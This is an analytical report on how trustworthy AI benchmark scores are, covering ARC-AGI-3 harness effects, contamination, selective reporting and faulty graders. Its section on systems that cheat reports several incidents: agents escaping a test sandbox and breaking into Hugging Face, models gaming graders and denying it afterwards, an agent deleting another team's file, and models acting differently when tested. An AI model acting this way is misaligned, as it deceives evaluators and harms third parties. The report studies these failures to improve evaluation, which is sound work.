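If five people finish a level in 40, 50, 60, 90 and 120 actions, the baseline is the middle count, 60, and a system that takes 80 actions scores (60/80)², or 56%. With five other people, the middle count might have been 50, which would give the same system 39%, or 90, which would give it the maximum of 115%.

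When an even number of people complete a level, the rule takes the slower of the two middle people, which adds a small bias. With two completions, the person chosen is on average slower than two thirds of all the people who could complete the level. With ten, they are slower than about 55%. Levels that very few people finish can therefore have more lenient baselines.

Much of this error cancels out over many games. Suppose every level has five completions and people's action counts typically differ from the median by a factor of about 1.6. A total score near 63% would then have an additional standard error of roughly 2 to 5 points, depending on whether the same fast or slow players affect the baseline on every level of a game. This error hardly affects how systems rank against each other, because they share the baseline, but it matters for a claim that a system has reached human level.

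It is also unclear what score counts as "human level". A score of 100% represents the typical pace of people who completed each level, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A system can therefore score well below 100% and still outperform the average tester.

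### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The prompt includes the statement that the model's "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so its replies can include notes for later turns, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each move. ARC Prize calls the other harness the Provider Adapter. It keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation.

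ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
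| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The gap at maximum effort is 35.9 points, about four times the 9-point margin calculated above, so sampling error can't explain it. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. In the 167 cases across the public and semi-private sets where both harnesses solved a game at the same level of effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

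In an analysis based on generalizability theory, the choice of harness accounts for 85% of the variance among the twelve scores, reasoning effort for 8%, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 7%. The interaction arises because effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter. These shares describe one model and would be different if the adapter scores were not so close to the maximum.

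Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the table with no reasoning as with low reasoning when run with the standard harness. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model reasons in its visible reply, which this harness keeps. That would also fit the high cost of the run. If so, scores with the standard harness depend partly on whether a model reasons privately or in its visible reply.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold no more than about 42 frames. On the public games, preserving the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced its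 output tokens by a factor of six.

ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. In September it began reporting both results.

People still make misleading comparisons by mixing scores from different harnesses. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges doing this too. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement but 37 points smaller. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without naming the harness.

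Results from later models show that the harness can also change the ranking. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with an adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness. ARC Prize's list puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead, but that model's score there was probably also achieved with an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher listed score |
|---|---|---|
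| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |

The second harness adds about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and 17 to Fable 5.2's, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one harness to the other.

### Harnesses built for the test

The adapter is not specific to ARC-AGI-3. Other harnesses are, and ARC Prize studied their effect before the launch. It paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search its own history. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

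*ARC-AGI-3* convincingly concludes that the model could read the grids well enough to play, because it nearly mastered one game once it had the right strategy. The paper also concludes that specially engineered harnesses are unsuitable for measuring progress towards AGI, because their results don't carry over to unseen games. This example doesn't support so broad a claim. TR87 isn't one of the three games the harness was built around, so the harness seems to have carried over to one unseen game and not to another.

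Later harnesses worked on many more games. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% and 38.3% on the same games with two others. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80, then kept the better result. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

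### Measuring a model or a system

On one reading, the harness distorts the measurement of the model. ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for, much as its human testers got no briefing. With a harness full of strategies for ARC games, the score would instead measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, and that a shared interface makes comparisons between companies' models consistent.

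No interface is neutral. Even the standard harness has a prompt, a rule about memory and a limit on length, and these suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a conversation, so discarding that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for. The human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

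DeepMind takes the other view, that evaluators should measure the whole system. Burnell and colleagues argue that isolating the core model is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the components may not be separable. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to what users get. They add that the human brain also has connected modules with different functions.

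Under this approach, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate score for a system that any developer can assemble from documented features. GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.35% with a harness designed for these games is also legitimate, but it is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. How much a score shows about general intelligence therefore depends mainly on whether anyone built the harness with the test in mind. Preserving a model's reasoning helps with almost any long task, while a strategy for ARC games helps only with those games. A simple check is to run the unchanged system on very different tasks, as Rodionov did.

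ARC Prize expects the distinction between model and harness to shift over time, because techniques that start in the harness can later become part of the model. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting models, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

A report of either kind of score needs to include the number of items and runs, a standard error that accounts for clustering, and the size of the human sample. The other requirements depend on the kind of score.

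A report on a model should give the exact version and reasoning effort, the full prompt, what the harness carries from one step to the next, and what it drops when the conversation gets too long. Every model should run under the same conditions. The report should also include results from at least one other reasonable harness, so that readers can see whether the ranking stays the same.

Evaluators should describe the whole system they tested, including its tools, its memory and any other models it calls. They should also report who built the harness, which test items the builders had seen, what each run cost, and whether customers can buy the same setup. Human test-takers should have comparable tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, or evaluators should explain how the conditions differed.

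For Astra, a claim about the model would then be "62.7% at maximum effort, with visible notes but no private reasoning carried between moves", with a margin of about 9 points if the assumed spread is right. A claim about the system would be "99.9% at high effort with OpenAI's context management, for $18,817".

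## Trustworthiness: whether outsiders can believe a reported score

A developer can report the version, harness and margin of error correctly and still publish a misleading score. The system's training data may have included near-copies of the test, or the developer may have run the test many times and published the best result. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the system may have cheated. Outsiders can rarely detect these problems from the score alone, and the company that knows most about the score usually benefits from a high one.

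### Contamination

A system that has seen the test can recall an answer instead of working it out. The direct way to find this contamination is to search the training data for the test items, but companies rarely let outsiders do this. Outsiders instead look for knowledge the system could have got only from the test.

One way to check whether a model has already seen a multiple-choice test is to hide a wrong option in a question and ask the model to fill it in. A capable model can work out the right answer, but not which wrong answers the test's author chose. Some commercial models supplied the hidden option in a study that Landgrebe and Smith cite. Landgrebe and Smith also describe OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of about 500 real software bugs that companies often used to show how well their models code. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models from several developers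 could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up.

Such results are strong evidence of contamination, but a negative result doesn't rule it out, because a model may have learned from a translated or reworded copy that the check misses. A review of 55 studies, also cited by Landgrebe and Smith, found no detection method that was consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

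*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that ARC data is well represented in Gemini 3 Deep Think, because the model's reasoning named colours it hadn't been given. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, while people see them in colour, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. When ARC Prize tested the model, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Guessing from the ten colours would match both digits correctly only once in 90 attempts on average. This doesn't show that the model was exposed to private puzzles, because the public ones use the same colours.

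### Training on look-alike tasks

A developer can inflate a model's score on a private test without seeing any of it, if the private items resemble the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents new puzzles in the style of the public set and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, then repeats the process, which can produce millions of puzzles.

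Suppose every puzzle combines three of 200 basic transformations, such as rotating a shape or filling a gap, which gives 1,313,400 possible combinations. If the developer generates N puzzles at random, the chance of missing a particular combination is about e^(−N/1,313,400). A thousand puzzles cover less than 0.1% of the combinations, a million cover 53%, and five million cover 98%. A model trained on five million has practised the combination behind almost every private puzzle, so it has much less need to work out anything new during the test.

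ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. To counter this, it makes the private items differ from the public ones. If the private puzzles in the example also used 100 transformations that appear in no public puzzle, only 29% of the private puzzles would consist entirely of familiar transformations. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, and ARC Prize deliberately gave the private games different mechanics. It also keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

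This makes look-alike training harder but not impossible, since a developer can invent many different games without copying the public ones. The official leaderboard is meant to discount gains from direct targeting "to the extent possible". But ARC Prize tests commercial models over the internet, so it cannot see how they were trained. GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both.

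### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model there in private and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

When many versions of a model are tested, the highest score is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equally good versions and normally distributed errors, it is about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error is 10 rating points, the score is about 20 points too high, which implies that the model would win 53% of votes against one that is actually its equal.

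Chatbot Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. If that score comes entirely from new votes, lucky errors from private testing don't inflate it. The company can still choose the version that voters like best, which may not be the most capable. Private testing also gives companies data about what users ask and prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, training on such data improved results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

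Llama 4 also shows that the model with the high score may not be the one people can use. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that several figures changed within hours on 3 September, and that some changed again by the next day:

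| Test | Model | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

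Some of the changes helped competitors. Two Claude models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

The FrontierMath figures are all consistent with a test of 41 problems. On a test that size, Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points would be four problems, and a rerun could plausibly change the results on that many. The hallucination figures are harder to judge. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. With 200 independent questions, a change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be due to chance, but with 5,000 it would almost certainly have another cause.

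A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.99%. These figures are close to ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high effort, so a likely explanation is that OpenAI switched to the setting with the best result. That would fit the announcement's disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort". OpenAI disclosed this rule, but it still selects the best of several attempts.

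Comparisons can mislead even if every number is correct. The widely repeated scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol came from different harnesses, and Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Tests with similar names can also measure different things. OpenAI gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, while TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own benchmark. Both tests found a large improvement over Sol, but neither figure measures how often Astra hallucinates in general.

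Companies can also leave tests out of the results they report. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* points out that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, although OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to such work. A missing result doesn't prove that the model did badly. But according to TNW, Artificial Analysis gave Astra a lower score than its predecessor on an economically weighted test and the same score on its overall index.

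The best protection is for a developer to announce the tests, settings and number of runs in advance, then publish every result. ARC Prize came close to publishing every result when it released all twelve of Astra's scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, suggested a more modest rule to Forlini, that companies should explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

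### Faulty items and graders

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found many faulty problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve. Landgrebe and Smith report that 59.4% of these had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests rejected working solutions.

The auditors looked only at problems that were difficult for the model, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. They found 82 faulty problems, which means at least 16% of the roughly 500 are faulty. If a solver that hasn't seen the solutions would fail all 82, its score can't be much above 84%, and top models' reported scores of nearly 80% were already close to that limit. Contamination can raise a score above the limit, because a model that has memorised the reference solution will pass a test that rejects every other correct answer.

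Examining failed attempts is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses tests that are too lenient, because those count wrong solutions as successes. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, found a few SWE-bench Verified problems that a model had passed by removing a check or writing code that handled only the test cases. An auditor therefore needs to examine a random sample of items, reading both successful and failed attempts. If 138 randomly chosen items had no flaws, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.2% of all items were faulty.

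When another language model grades the answers, it makes different errors. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which such graders preferred longer answers and gave credit for citations and formatting, whether or not the answer was right. The evaluator can estimate this bias by comparing the grading model's scores with those of people who don't know which system wrote each answer.

### Systems that cheat

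Even when the answer key is correct, a system can score well without solving the problem. CAISI describes two ways an agent can cheat. It can find the solution during the test, for example by searching the internet, or it can satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task. Unlike contamination in training, searching for the answer can happen even if the test is newer than the model.

In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

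*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in July that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Asking the models about it afterwards was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI used another language model to review the records of each attempt, and treats the resulting counts as minimums because the reviewer can miss cases.

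The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the two news reports:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
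| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The three Google models differ from one another by more than 50 points. This fits AISI's conclusion that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and doesn't simply rise or fall with capability. The small differences at the top of the table mean little, because an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others.

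Cheating can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A solves 60% of tasks honestly and cheats successfully on 1% of the rest, while system B solves 45% honestly and cheats successfully on half of the rest. A then scores 60.4% and B scores 72.5%. Gray Swan's rates can't be used to correct scores, though, because they depend on its scenarios and cover more than fooling a grader. For example, in one scenario an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using. CAISI also found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes on most of its benchmarks.

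Evaluators can cut off internet access, repair loopholes and read the records of successful attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead places detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can count how often agents use them. No person or language model has to recognise the cheating, but the count covers only the planted shortcuts.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A model that behaves well only during tests will look more trustworthy than it is, and one that performs below its ability will look less capable. Evaluators can make tests more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use, but they can't assume the two will match.

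### Who pays for, sees and runs a benchmark

When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had apparently told Epoch AI, which created it, to keep the funding secret until the day of the presentation. The arrangement drew public attention after an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't been told about it.

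Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI held back to check results independently. A developer with access can benefit even without training on the problems, by concentrating training on the same topics or by releasing the version of a model that scores best on them.

Paying for a benchmark is only one source of influence. It also matters who can see the items and who runs the test:

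| Test | Who wrote the items | Who could see them | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, o3's first score | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's funding | Epoch AI and, for most items, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's hallucination test | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | ARC Prize | ARC Prize, with some risk of leaks through developers' servers | ARC Prize |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, with a similar risk | Gray Swan |

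An independent examiner can still depend on the companies it tests. ARC Prize needed early access from OpenAI to publish its results on the day Astra launched. OpenAI's announcement also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praising Astra. These ties are a reason for caution, but ARC Prize published the much lower score from its standard harness at the same time and declined to call Astra an AGI. The FrontierMath arrangement was worse mainly because readers didn't know about it. Gray Swan now publishes an independence policy and a list of changes with its results, so readers can at least look for such problems.

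### Private, public and generated items

Keeping test items private is the most effective protection against contamination, but it makes other problems harder to find. Outside researchers can discover a faulty answer or a loophole in a public benchmark, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. If ARC Prize's private games had similar faults, only ARC Prize and its few partners could find them.

Private test items also become less private over time, because each test of a commercial model sends them to the developer's servers. ARC Prize's offline contest avoids this, but it excludes the leading commercial models because their developers don't share the weights.

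When test questions are public, anyone can check them and repeat the test, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can do new tasks. Public questions are still useful for finding weaknesses, because a model that fails a fair problem it could have practised on probably can't do that kind of task.

A program that generates new items for each test prevents particular questions from leaking, and its code can be public. But if the generator is narrow, it is easy to train a system on similar items. Someone also has to show that each new item has one correct answer and can be solved. C-test ONE does this for series, but it is much harder for items such as research plans, where no program can confirm that an answer is good.

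For a claim of general intelligence, private test items that differ from anything public seem the best choice, if an auditor independent of both the developer and the examiner can inspect them. The examiner could publish the items after retiring them, so that others can check old scores. Before the test, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the items combined with a long random number. The hash reveals nothing useful about the items, but once the items and the number are released, anyone can recompute it to confirm that the examiner didn't change the items.

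None of these choices prevents selective reporting, so the auditor also needs a complete record of the runs.

### Independent verification in 2026

Most public data on the safety of AI models still comes from their developers, according to InternetUA, but independent testing has grown. ARC Prize announced its verification programme in November 2025, Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models, and Artificial Analysis added more private test sets to its index in September 2026. These groups run the tests themselves, so a developer cannot report only its best run.

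Computation is a large part of the cost. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on 55 games cost about $359,000, based on its published costs. Repeating every run five times to measure the variation between runs would cost about $1.8 million for one model on one benchmark. By comparison, paying ten people to try each of the 135 games costs less than $29,000 at ARC Prize's rates, not counting staff or rejected games. An evaluator with a limited budget could test fewer reasoning levels and repeat the most important ones.

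Checking for cheating also takes staff time. AISI reviews records by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and warns that this slows its work. It also warns that cheating can make a result unusable, and notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Pressure to publish before a launch leaves less time for these checks, although that is when a company's claims get the most attention.

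Even a careful outside test usually covers only the model's behaviour. To find out whether a developer trained on look-alike tasks, an auditor would need to see the training data or detailed records of how the developer made it. To confirm that customers get the same model that was scored, the auditor would also have to test the public version after launch.
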